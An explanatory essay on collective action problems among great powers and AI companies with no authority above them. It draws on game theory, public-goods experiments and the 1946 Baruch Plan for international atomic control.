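# Collective action problems among the most powerful actors: states and AI developers with no authority above them

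## What a collective action problem is, and what changes when nobody can enforce a solution

A collective action problem is a situation in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all the parties worse off than joint effort or restraint would. Examples include overfishing, arms races, and trade unions whose members all want higher wages but would rather not pay dues. Inside a country, the usual remedy is an authority that can compel everyone involved. A government, for example, taxes its citizens to pay for street lighting instead of relying on voluntary contributions. The most powerful states have no such authority above them. The companies that build the most capable AI models do have governments above them, but those governments may decline to act, and none of them can simply give orders to a rival country's companies. The question for both groups is what, if anything, can take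 the place of an enforcer.

### Five companies and one bill

Suppose five companies could fund a safety programme, such as a set of tests that any AI developer can run on its models. The programme costs 100 and is worth 40 to each company. If all five share the bill equally, each pays 20 and gains 20 overall. If one company pays the whole bill, it loses 60. If four companies split the bill, each pays 25 and gains 15, while the fifth pays nothing and gains 40. So every company prefers sharing the bill to having no programme, but each would gain most if the other four paid.

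The programme is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. Economists often also require that one person's use leaves no less for others. Street lighting meets both conditions. Fish in the open sea meet only the first, because nobody can keep other boats away but each fish can be caught only once. Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that the temptation to free ride can cause harm even if nobody actually does so. If all five companies wait for one another, no programme exists. The entry also distinguishes contributing money or effort from contributing through restraint, such as limiting pollution. Disarmament and slower AI development are also forms of restraint, which outsiders often cannot see at all, whereas a payment is recorded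 in somebody's accounts.

Two companies splitting the bill would each lose 10, but three would each gain about 7. If exactly three were willing, and each knew that the programme would collapse without it, none of them would have a reason to leave. A company's choice therefore depends a lot on whether it believes the programme would collapse without its share.

The economist Mancur Olson built the modern theory around that belief. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson 1965) argued that self-interested members of a large group will not pay for something they unanimously agree they want unless someone coerces them or offers each contributor a private benefit. The exception is what Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone. If the programme is worth 120 to one of the five companies, perhaps because that company has the most to lose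 from an accident, it will pay the full 100 and still gain 20, while the other four gain 40 each without paying. By Olson's test, a member will pay alone if its share of the total benefit is larger than the cost divided by that total. When all five companies value the programme at 40, each has 20 per cent of the benefit and the cost is 50 per cent of it, so nobody pays alone. With the large member, the total benefit rises to 280. That member's share is 43 per cent, and the cost is only 36 per cent of the total.

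Olson called this a tendency for the small to "exploit" the great, and thought it could help to explain why large countries bear disproportionate shares of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. The large member solves only part of the problem, however, because it stops paying once further spending would cost it more than it gains. Suppose that expanding the programme would cost another 100, and would be worth 60 to the large company and 20 to each of the others. The expansion would be worth 140 to the group, but the large company would still refuse to pay for it.

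Olson placed an intermediate group between the privileged group and the very large one. No member of an intermediate group would provide the public good alone, but there are few enough members to notice who contributes. Olson did not predict whether such a group would get its public good, but he held that it would need some coordination to do so. The five companies with equal stakes are an intermediate group, and so are the great powers on most issues.

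### What a fine does

The standard two-party model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners. The table below shows one common choice of payoffs, with A's payoff first in each cell.

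| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

A court that fines every defector changes these payoffs. Against a cooperating partner, defection now brings 5 minus the fine, so a fine above 2 makes it worse than the 3 from cooperating. Against a defecting partner, a fine above 1 is enough. Any fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other side does, and neither party has to trust the other. A fine of 1.5 would deter a party that expects its partner to defect, but one that expects cooperation would still earn 3.5 by defecting. If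 the court catches only half of all defectors, the fine must exceed 4 to have the same effect on a party that maximizes its average payoff.

Courts also cost money. The encyclopedia's entry on free riding describes enforcement as replacing one free rider problem with a more tolerable one, since the group spends resources on monitoring and punishment that it could have saved if everyone had contributed.

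Some failures to cooperate have a different structure. In an assurance game, also called the stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If half a stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and waiting for a stag alone 0, then both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable outcomes, because neither hunter gains by switching alone. A hunter who thinks his partner will turn up with probability p expects 4p from hunting stag, so he should do it only if p is above 75 per cent. Larger parties need more confidence in each member. If the hunt needs five hunters and each of the other four independently turns up 90 per cent of the time, all four turn up only 66 per cent of the time, so with the same payoffs a hunter should choose hare.

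The two games call for different remedies. A fine would work in both, but hunters who merely doubt each other don't need one. An inspector with no power to punish could be enough, provided both sides believe the reports. People often disagree about which game a real rivalry resembles. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) recounts that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms competition both ways. In one reading a state arms whatever its rivals do, and in the other it arms only because it expects them to.

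### What repetition can do without a fine

Most rivals meet more than once. Suppose two parties play the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other cheats, then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. It is an extreme form of reciprocity, which means cooperating only while the other side does. Whether the threat of permanent defection works depends on how much the parties care about later rounds, which the discount factor measures. A factor of 0.9 means that a payoff one round from now is worth 90 per cent of the same payoff today. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list impatience, inflation and death among the reasons the factor might be below one.

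Cheating takes time to discover. If discovery takes k rounds, a cheater collects 5 in each of them and 1 in every round afterwards, while a party that keeps the agreement collects 3 throughout. Write δ for the discount factor. Averaged per round, with later rounds weighted less, cheating is worth 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, or 5 − 4δᵏ. Cooperation holds when that is no more than 3, which gives

$$\delta^k \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

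The top of the fraction is the extra gain per round from cheating unnoticed. The bottom is the drop in the cheater's income once the other side finds out. If discovery takes one round, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough. The parties need about 0.79 if it takes three rounds, and about 0.94 if it takes twelve. If a round is a month, a treaty whose violations stay hidden for a year can survive only between parties that value next month nearly as much as this one.

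*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) derives the same condition for two states in continuous time, with an explicit term for the delay in detection. Fearon notes that if states could detect and answer a violation instantly, they would gain nothing in the short term from reneging, so there would be no enforcement problem. He also shows that lopsided agreements between equally powerful states are harder to keep. With the payoffs above, if the terms give one side 2.5 a round and the other 3.5, the disadvantaged side keeps the agreement only when δᵏ is at least 0.625. With a delay of three rounds, the minimum δ rises from 0.79 to about 0.86.

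Detection can also fail outright. Dasdan models violations that raise the alarm only with some probability, assuming no false alarms. In the game above, certain detection after one round requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. If each round of cheating has a one in four chance of raising the alarm, the requirement rises to 0.8, so monitoring this poor does about as much harm as a three-round delay in detection. These figures come from a model, and Dasdan says that neither the discount factors nor the detection probabilities have been measured for AI development. Anyone who claims on this basis to know whether an AI agreement would hold is guessing at both.

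The threat of punishment is weaker still when a party can win a prize that ends the game, such as a decisive military lead or a technology that leaves rivals unable to catch up. Even a chance that the game will end has the same effect as impatience. If the parties' own discount factor is 0.9 and cheating takes three rounds to discover, a chance of more than about 12 per cent per round that the game stops, with nothing left to play for, is enough to undo cooperation. The problem is worse if cheating is what wins the prize. If three rounds of secret effort produce a permanent lead, the cheater wins before it can be punished. A patient party then has, if anything, a stronger reason to cheat, because it values a permanent lead more.

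Fearon's main point is that patience has a second drawback even when no such prize exists. Parties must choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and they usually disagree about which one. He models the choice as a contest in which each side holds out and the first to give in accepts the worse terms. The longer the parties expect the agreement to last, the more the better terms are worth, and the longer both hold out. In his formula, halving the rate at which states discount the future doubles the expected wait. He thinks this holding out may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the usual account based on cheating. The model also implies that states have no reason to negotiate seriously when they expect no agreement to be enforceable, so the serious negotiations historians can study come disproportionately from problems where monitoring was feasible.

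### Why the worst failures may gather at the top

These pieces support an argument about where the most harmful failures of cooperation should turn up.

1. When the parties to a dispute are weak, someone stronger can settle it, by fining those who defect or by protecting those who cooperate.
2. Every chain of authority of this kind ends somewhere, and the strongest parties have nobody above them.
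3. The more powerful a party is, the more harm it can do when it fails to cooperate.
4. So the failures that nobody resolves should tend to be failures among the strongest parties, and those should also be the most harmful ones.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people of roughly equal power who can all hurt one another will live in a war of all against all unless a sovereign makes it against their interest to attack each other (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entry on free riding). The sovereign does this by changing the payoffs, as the fine does above, and doesn't need to improve anyone's character. Experimenters have since tested the claim on small groups, and people behaved better than Hobbes expected.

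Bank runs are a modern example of a collective action problem that a higher authority can solve. If depositors expect others to withdraw their money, each does best to withdraw first, and a sound bank can fail. Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, up to the insured limit. Dasdan compares this case with the arms race, where the parties are states and the obstacle to an enforceable disarmament agreement is international anarchy. No authority above the great powers can offer them similar protection against each other.

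Anarchy here means the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) made it the starting point for a school of thought which held that, because no body governs states as a state governs its citizens, each state must ultimately look after itself. Fearon cites Waltz among the realists, scholars who held that cooperation was harder in situations like the prisoner's dilemma and implied that such situations were especially common and fundamental in world politics. In the 1980s, cooperation theorists, including the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, accepted that states live under anarchy but used the repeated game to argue that the realists were too pessimistic about cooperation.

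Hobbes's theory partly explains why the great powers don't set up a sovereign, as his individuals do. Everybody may prefer some sovereign to none but disagree about which, since each candidate favours some subjects over others, and a fight over the choice can leave them with none. Unlimited power raises the stakes of that fight, because a body able to compel the United States, Russia and China would be extremely valuable to capture. This has been a problem for proposals to create such a body, beginning with the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

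Olson argues in his dictionary article *Collective Action* (2008) that anarchy is rare inside countries because conquerors profit from imposing order. They can collect more tax from a population with laws and property than from one without. On this account, governments arise much more from conquest than from agreement. That would explain why the nuclear powers, which nobody has conquered, have no authority above them.

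The argument establishes only a tendency. Its first step is that someone stronger *can* settle disputes among the weak, but governments leave many of these disputes unsettled, as in a civil war. It also doesn't follow that strong parties fail to cooperate more often than weak ones. The claim is about which problems remain unsolved after authorities have acted, and how much damage those problems can do.

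### Two objections

The most powerful actors are few, and small groups cooperate more easily. David Hume observed in the 1730s that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Olson developed this observation into a theory, and in the later article he writes that a group that is sufficiently small and has time to bargain will normally get the collective goods it wants. If that is right, voluntary cooperation should work best among the most powerful actors, and the lack of an enforcer matters less than it seems to.

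This is a serious objection, and it rules out any claim that parties without an enforcer are bound to fail. But small numbers help only under certain conditions, two of which come from Olson himself. One is that members notice what the others do. Olson defined noticing by the information and institutions a group actually has, not by its size, so two states that cannot see into each other's laboratories do not meet this condition.

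The other concerns rivalry. Olson separated groups that welcome newcomers from groups that would like to shrink. Firms lobbying for a tariff welcome every additional member and lose little if one firm stays out. The same firms trying to hold up prices by cutting output are in a much worse position, because a firm that stays out can expand and take their customers. Such a scheme often needs every firm, so each can threaten to leave unless it gets most of the gain. Olson was clear that the difference lies in the group's objective, not its membership. By his reasoning, five AI companies would resemble the firms lobbying for a tariff if they paid for shared safety tests, and the firms cutting output if they agreed to slow down.

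A holdout with weapons can do more than take customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma reports the philosopher Philip Pettit's point that if everyone disarms but one, the rest are worse off than if nobody had disarmed, because the holdout can now subjugate them. Somebody who dodges a tax does no comparable harm to his neighbours. The most powerful actors are few, but on the most important questions each may be able to block a solution by refusing to cooperate, and one that trusts the wrong rival risks losing far more than its own contribution.

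The other objection is that some grave dangers come from weak actors. A small group with a dangerous pathogen needs neither an army nor a large budget. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, made a similar point about AI when the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. Under the bargain behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, states that forgo nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology. That bargain dealt with weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, whereas AI weapons will probably be cheap to build and easy to hide. The article said that most states could not yet build AI weapons, but predicted that they would soon be able to.

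If capacity for harm stops growing in step with power, the third step of the argument fails, but part of the argument can be saved. Weak actors live under governments that could restrain them, and when a government doesn't try, much of the harm may fall on other countries. A state that polices its own territory therefore contributes to a public good, and a state that neglects to do so is a free rider. To that extent, the danger from weak actors is also a collective action problem among governments, with no authority above them to solve it. But governments that cooperated perfectly could still miss a handful of people in a rented laboratory, which would be a failure of detection rather than cooperation. The argument therefore holds for failures of cooperation, but it does not show that the gravest dangers of every kind come from the strong.

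### States and companies

Unlike a great power, an AI company has a government above it that can fine it, tax it or forbid what it is doing, even if its budget is as large. According to the Just Security article, China's crackdown on its largest technology firms between 2020 and 2023 cost trillions of dollars in market value. In the example of the safety programme, a government with authority over all five companies could charge each of them 20 and leave each 20 better off, so the companies might even welcome the charge.

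Whether the government will act is uncertain. According to the same article, most states worry more about regulating AI too much than too little, because they fear development will move elsewhere, and the states with the most leverage over the industry have the least interest in using it. Suppose the fifth company is abroad. The government can still bill the other four 25 each. Each of them gains 15, the foreign company gains 40 without paying, and the programme goes ahead. But an order to slow down would hold back only those four and leave the market to the fifth. Before giving such an order, the government has to consider what the foreign government will do, so the companies' problem becomes a problem between two states. Dasdan cites a 2016 formal model of the race between AI developers, in which competition leads teams to skimp on safety. When the developers are in different countries,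 their governments face a similar temptation.

*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021), a summary of a review written with Seth Baum, groups the proposed solutions into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community concerned, and concludes that no single approach covers the whole range of problems. Some of the problems are mild because the developers' interests mostly coincide, as they do on common technical platforms, and they need to coordinate more than they need to be policed. Where interests diverge, a company that would accept a limit if its rivals had to accept it too can ask its government to impose one on all of them, but a great power has no authority above it to ask. Such requests from companies deserve some suspicion. The Just Security article attributes the largest companies' calls for regulation at least partly to the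 hope that friendly rules will consolidate their position and raise their competitors' costs.

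## Experiments on groups that must cooperate without an enforcer

Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Experimenters test this claim by giving small groups a collective action problem with real money at stake. They can then let the players talk, or let them fine one another, and see what changes.

### Talk, fines and a shared pool

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, used a game that works like a fishery. In each round, eight players divided their tokens between a common pool and a safe investment that paid 5 cents a token. Each token in the pool earned 23 cents, less a quarter of a cent for every token in the pool. The group did best with 36 tokens in the pool, each earning 14 cents. One more token would then earn its owner about 8 cents more than the safe investment, but cost the other seven players about 8 cents in total.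 Self-interested players would therefore keep adding tokens until the pool held 64, which would leave them about 40 per cent of the possible gain.

*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) later summarised the results. When players had ten tokens each and could not talk, they got 37 per cent of the possible gain, close to the prediction. With 25 tokens each, they could damage the pool much more, and they ended up slightly worse off than if nobody had touched it. The table compares the 25-token groups.

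| What the players could do | Share of possible gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | no fines |
| Talk before each round | 62% | no fines |
| Fine one another, under imposed rules | 39% | gains wiped out |
| Talk once, then fine under imposed rules | 85% | 69% |
| Agree on their own fines (four groups) | 93% | 90% |

In the sessions that allowed talking, players spoke face to face before each round and then decided in private. Nobody enforced their agreements. Players later learned only the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but not who. Even so, the ten-token groups reached nearly 100 per cent of the possible gain, and players broke their promises in only 19 of 368 decisions. The 25-token groups broke theirs 13 per cent of the time. Players scolded the unknown cheat, who usually went back to the agreed amount.

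Fines did much less good when players could not talk. A player could pay between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from another. Players did this often, mostly to fine those who had overused the pool, although standard theory predicts that nobody will pay to punish others when everyone shares the benefit. The fees and fines used up so much money that the group gained nothing. Some players who had been fined also fined those they suspected of fining them, without knowing who had done it.

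For the last row of the table, the experimenters recalled experienced players and let them decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four of six groups adopted fines, and their members broke the agreement only 4 per cent of the time. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom 2009) reports that these groups kept 90 per cent after fines. The two groups that adopted no agreement reached 56 per cent and had a defection rate of 42 per cent.

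The 39 and 93 per cent are not a fair comparison of imposed and chosen rules, because the groups that chose their own fines had also talked. A better comparison is with groups that talked once and then used imposed fines, which kept 69 per cent. The four groups that chose their fines also had more practice, and a group able to agree on fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

*Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, by DeCaro, Janssen and Lee, reports a cleaner test, in which the experimenters decided which of 40 groups could vote on their rules. Groups that voted and could enforce the rules cooperated most, and they kept cooperating after the experimenters took enforcement away. Groups with imposed rules and enforcement cooperated least, even less than groups with imposed rules and no enforcement.

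Ostrom describes a field experiment in Colombia in which people from five villages could discuss their use of a forest, while people from five others faced a rule limiting it, with a one in sixteen chance of inspection in each round. The villagers under the rule harvested more. At those odds, only a fine above sixteen times the gain from cheating would deter a self-interested player. Enforcement seems to have been too weak to deter overharvesting, but the rule may still have discouraged voluntary restraint. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a later experiment on a shared resource, in which letting players punish one another raised neither cooperation nor yield, whereas informal agreements raised both.

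Great powers resemble the groups that did well in that they can talk and write their own rules. Ostrom reports that nobody, either in the laboratory or in the fisheries and irrigation systems her colleagues studied, used the grim trigger of permanent defection that the theory of repeated games suggests. People preferred milder penalties and usually gave a cheat the chance to return to the agreement.

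### Paying to punish

The players in these sessions met the same people repeatedly and did not know when the game would end, so they may have fined others to get better behaviour later. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tried to remove that motive. Their subjects, 112 students in Zurich, played ten rounds in groups of four and knew that the tenth was the last. Some groups stayed together, while others were reshuffled every round so that players were very unlikely to meet again.

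Each of the four players received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a joint project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to every player, so the group gained 1.6 while the contributor got back only 0.4. If everyone contributed everything, each earned 32. A free rider among three full contributors earned 44, while the others earned 24 each.

In the punishment rounds, players saw what each of the others had given and could assign points against them. The first point cost the punisher one token and took away 10 per cent of the target's income from that round. If each of the three contributors spent one token to punish the free rider, his income fell from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than he would have earned by cooperating.

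| Average contribution in the last round, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Players punished others even in the last round, when they had nothing to gain by it, and they punished a player more the further his contribution fell below the others' average. Fehr and Gächter think the main cause was anger. They asked a separate set of people how they would feel towards somebody who gave 2 when the others had given between 14 and 18, and the median answer was 6 on a seven-point scale of annoyance. Anger can make a threat credible because the free rider expects punishment that a self-interested player would never pay for. The experiment can't show whether a government gets angry in a comparable way and acts on it against its own interests.

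In the opening round, groups that could punish earned about 40 per cent less than groups that could not. Among groups that could punish, those with fixed membership were ahead by the fourth round, while those whose members were reshuffled took nine rounds. By the last round, the fixed groups earned roughly 20 per cent more than groups without punishment, and the reshuffled groups roughly 10 per cent more. The early fines had made the threat believable, so players had less need to punish later.

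### When the punished can strike back

Free riders in that experiment could not retaliate directly because players knew how many points they had received but not who had sent them. A great power will know who punished it, so anyone who punishes one has to expect retaliation.

Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage to Fehr and Gächter's game, after the punishment stage, in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to punish those people back. If the free rider with 44 tokens in the earlier example returns one point to a contributor who has 24, the contributor loses another 2.4 tokens, so the cost of having punished him rises from 1 token to 3.4.

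*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), an early version of the study, reports an experiment with 84 students in groups of four. In groups reshuffled every round, where players could take revenge on those who punished them, punishment raised average contributions by only 5 per cent, from 3.59 to 3.77 tokens. In Fehr and Gächter's reshuffled groups, where revenge was impossible, punishment raised contributions by 211 per cent. The rise was only 51 per cent in Nikiforakis's own control session without revenge, so part of the gap between the two studies may come from differences between the players.

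*Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) reports that players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. This made cooperators less willing to punish, and cooperation broke down. Groups earned less than groups with no punishment, because they spent money on punishment and retaliation and got little cooperation in return. In an earlier draft, Nikiforakis compared the cooperators' reluctance to punish with that of governments toward countries that refused to sign the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

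*Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016) describes other experiments with much the same result. In one study, bystanders could punish a player who had taken money from somebody else, but they punished much less when that player could retaliate. This is discouraging for any arrangement that relies on third countries to defend the victim of a violation.

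Their own experiment is more encouraging. They put 192 students in Valencia into fixed groups of four for 30 rounds and gave each player a permanent number, so that players could track what each of the others had done. Nikiforakis had changed the numbers every round. In some groups, a player who punished another could add a message saying how much people should contribute and why. In others, anyone who retaliated had to write to the person he was punishing. Either kind of message raised contributions and earnings, but combining them raised neither any further. When they compared their results with earlier ones, they found no sign that the possibility of revenge lowered cooperation when players had permanent numbers. States also know who did what in the past, and they usually explain their sanctions. The damage Nikiforakis found may therefore have arisen partly because his players were anonymous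 and could not communicate, though the Valencia players were equals and could do one another only limited harm.

### A known danger and an uncertain one

In all of these games, a little more cooperation brought a little more benefit. Some dangers instead do almost no harm until they pass a threshold, and then everybody suffers a large loss. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into the group's joint account. If the account reached €120, the students kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the treatment.

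Each player's fair share of the €120 target was €20. Suppose a group that misses the target has a 90 per cent risk of losing the money its players have kept. A player who expects the other five to pay €100 between them keeps €20 by paying his share. If he pays nothing, the group misses the target and he can expect to keep only €4. If he expects the others to pay nothing, he can't reach €120 alone and should keep his money. The game is therefore a stag hunt with six hunters. Only five of the ten groups reached the target.

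One group in ten reached the target when the risk was 50 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent. With a 10 per cent risk, a player who pays nothing can expect to keep €36, so missing the target was better on average for the whole group. With a 50 per cent risk, paying a fair share and paying nothing are worth the same on average. The 90 per cent treatment was the only one in which missing the target was clearly worse for the group.

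Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, tested what happens when nobody knows how much a group must contribute to avoid a loss. Players in groups of ten each had 20 chips to contribute, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each player 5 cents, but each player lost €15 if the group's total fell short of a threshold. The threshold was 150 chips in one treatment and anywhere between 100 and 200 in another, with every value equally likely. Players could exchange nonbinding proposals and pledges beforehand.

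With a known threshold, 15 chips from each player are exactly enough. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves 95 cents and loses €15, so nobody wants to defect once the others have contributed. The threat of catastrophe deters defection as a fine would, but no one has to impose it. The players still have a coordination problem, because they must agree on who gives what and believe that the others will deliver.

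An uncertain threshold removes this penalty. Within the range from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Every chip also pays each player 5 cents, so the contributor gets back 20 cents for a chip that costs €1. The ten players together get €2, so the group gains from the chip, but each player still does better if someone else contributes it. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, although the average threshold and the loss are the same as before.

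The groups behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. They almost always avoided catastrophe when they knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when they did not. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference as long as they knew the threshold.

More precise knowledge can therefore make cooperation easier, but it may have to be very precise. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, an expensive chip pays for itself when

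$$\frac{15}{R}+0.05 \ge 1$$

which requires a range of fewer than about 16 chips. Narrowing it from 100 chips to 50 would change nothing for a self-interested player. In a follow-up from 2014, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found markedly different behaviour on either side of such a line. Parties to a real dispute would also have to believe the estimate, and a party that wants to delay has a reason to question it.

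### How far the results carry

The stakes were small. Fehr and Gächter's subjects earned about $34 for two hours, including $12.50 for turning up, and nobody risked losing a job or going to war. The reliance on students is less of a concern, because Ostrom reports that more than 200 Colombian forest users played a version of the pool game, with and without communication, and behaved broadly as university students had.

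The assumption that players have equal power is harder to set aside. In *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) gave some members of each six-person group more money than others, in a game like Milinski's. Unequal groups reached the target less often, though pledges helped. The groups that succeeded tended to be those whose richer members gave more early on. The richer players could contribute more, but they had no greater power to harm anyone.

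Governments and company executives also act for other people, who may replace them. In *Humans Choose Representatives Who Enforce Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), players elected representatives to play the threshold game for them and could vote them out after each game. Players tended to elect selfish representatives, who contributed less while fairer ones made up almost all of the shortfall. Groups could still cooperate with selfish representatives in this experiment, but others paid more of the cost.

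The most important difference is that the laboratory is itself an enforcer. The software records every contribution correctly and collects every fine. A player can't hide what he did, refuse to pay, or seize the others' winnings, and in Nikiforakis's game punishment could not reduce a player's first-stage income below zero. Even the groups that wrote their own rules relied on the experimenters to carry them out. The experiments thus measure how willing people are to punish a cheat when the cheating is plain and the cheat cannot resist. A state that wants to punish a great power must first establish that the great power cheated, and then impose the penalty itself on a target that can fight back.

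## The Baruch Plan of 1946: an attempt to create the missing authority

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work. Under the plan, no state could veto its own punishment. That December a United Nations commission endorsed the proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

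### An owner instead of an inspector

The proposal began as a report for the US State Department. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what people soon called the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, headed the committee in charge. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, chaired its board of expert advisers, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

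The advisers unanimously rejected the obvious idea of letting each country develop atomic energy, having it promise not to build bombs, and sending inspectors. Making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs are largely the same process, so an inspector would have to work out what a government intended to do with a plant. The advisers cited an estimate that one type of uranium plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Good scientists would not want such a job, and inspectors who did no research of their own might fail to recognise a factory that worked on an unfamiliar principle.

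The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, and would alone do research on atomic explosives. Countries could run safer facilities, such as research reactors, under licence. Anyone else who operated a dangerous plant would be breaking the agreement, whatever the plant was for, so nobody would need to prove intent. In the repeated game described earlier, this shortens the time that cheating goes undetected.

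The authority would have had almost no force of its own. Barnard and colleagues thought that a United Nations guard at its plants could offer little more than token resistance to the host country. They relied instead on spreading the authority's plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one government seized those on its soil, the others would be warned and could take over those on theirs. This arrangement was much closer to a self-enforcing agreement with a clear warning of violations than to a court that collects fines.

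### Baruch adds punishment

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) attributes the choice largely to his acceptability to Congress and conservatives. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote parts of it.

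Baruch's speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces in full, kept the authority but made punishment central. He wanted penalties as immediate and certain as possible for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. The United Nations Charter let any of five countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) veto a penalty in the Security Council, and Baruch insisted that this veto not protect violators. He estimated that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

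Acheson and the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto did not matter. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission, and abolishing the veto would not make them willing to fight. The authority Baruch proposed could have punished the Soviet Union only if its other members chose to go to war.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made a very different proposal.

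| | Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | International authority owns and runs them | Authority owns or manages them | Remain national |
| Uranium mining | Authority runs it | Mostly private, under the authority's control | Remains national |
| American bombs | Production ends at an unspecified stage | Production ends once controls work | Destroyed within three months |
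| Punishment | Mainly a warning to other states | Certain penalties, no veto | National laws and the Security Council, with the veto |

### Who goes first

Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have joined in roughly this order.

1. Governments would agree on a charter, with the United States disclosing enough atomic theory for the others to understand it.
2. The authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, and bring it under control.
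3. It would take over the American plants and build similar ones in other countries.
4. Once the whole system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

If the United States had changed its mind after the survey, it would have known a great deal about the Soviet programme, possibly including where to bomb it, and would still have had its own bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the process halfway and lost little. Barnard and colleagues had presented much the same feature as a safeguard, assuring American readers that their country would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed during the transition.

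Gromyko's proposed sequence exposed the Americans instead. Under his timetable, reported in June 1946 in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, governments would destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws against violations within six. He offered no inspections to confirm that nobody was building new ones, so a secret Soviet programme could then have produced the world's only atomic bombs. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* quotes Truman as unwilling to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that other countries could not arm.

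Some invented numbers show how much trust each order required. Say that working controls are worth 10 to each side, compared with carrying on as before, and that a side which makes its concession and is then abandoned loses 30. If the Soviet Union must open up first, and believes that the Americans will follow with probability *p*, it can expect

$$10p - 30(1-p)$$

which is above zero only if *p* is more than 75 per cent. The Americans need the same confidence if they must disarm first. The side that moves second takes no such risk, since the other has already delivered, so each has a good reason to insist on going second even if both would like the agreement to succeed.

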